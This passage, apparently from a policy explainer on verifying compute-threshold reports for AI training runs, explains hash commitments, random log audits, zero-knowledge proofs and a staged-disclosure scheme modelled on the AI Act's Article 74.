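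The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a laptop could hash all 900 figures with two decimal places from 1.00 × 10^26 to 9.99 × 10^26 in less than a second and see which one matched.

A commitment hides everything in the file until the developer opens it, so before then the agency cannot tell whether the run is above the threshold, add up a developer's runs or compare the figure with the state's. A developer can also commit to a false figure. Zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced method, can show that a committed figure is below a threshold without revealing the figure, but they too depend on the developer having entered the right number.

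Commitments are therefore more useful for detailed records than for the basic facts. A developer could send a hash of each day's logs and keep the logs themselves. Inspectors could later choose which days to open and compare those logs with the electricity records. If the developer had falsified 10 days of a 100-day run, inspectors who opened 20 days at random would have a 90% chance of including at least one false day, without seeing the other 80 days. The treaty would have to treat refusing to open a file, or losing the random number, as a breach.

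### Staged disclosure

These methods can be combined so that a developer reveals more only when a check fails. The AI Act follows this principle for its "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring. Under *Article 74*, authorities can see the source code only if they need it to assess the system, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient.

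For training runs, the stages could be:

1. Every developer reports its name and the run's dates, sites, chips and FLOP, and sends daily hashes of its logs.
2. If the report differs too much from the state's, the developer has three days to provide the chip-hours and an explanation.
3. If that does not settle the matter, inspectors open a random sample of the logs at the developer's premises.
4. If the logs do not match the other evidence, inspectors read the code on site and repeat part of the run there.

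Most honest developers would never go beyond the first stage. But the agency would miss violations that cause no discrepancy, such as when a developer reports the right FLOP but skips the safety tests it promised. The agency should therefore also select a few runs at random each year for the third stage. Each stage needs a short deadline, or a developer could finish the run while still answering questions.

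Staged disclosure also makes clerical errors more serious, because inspectors might read the logs of developers whose only mistake was using the wrong unit. Fixed units and common identifiers would therefore protect trade secrets as well as improve accuracy.
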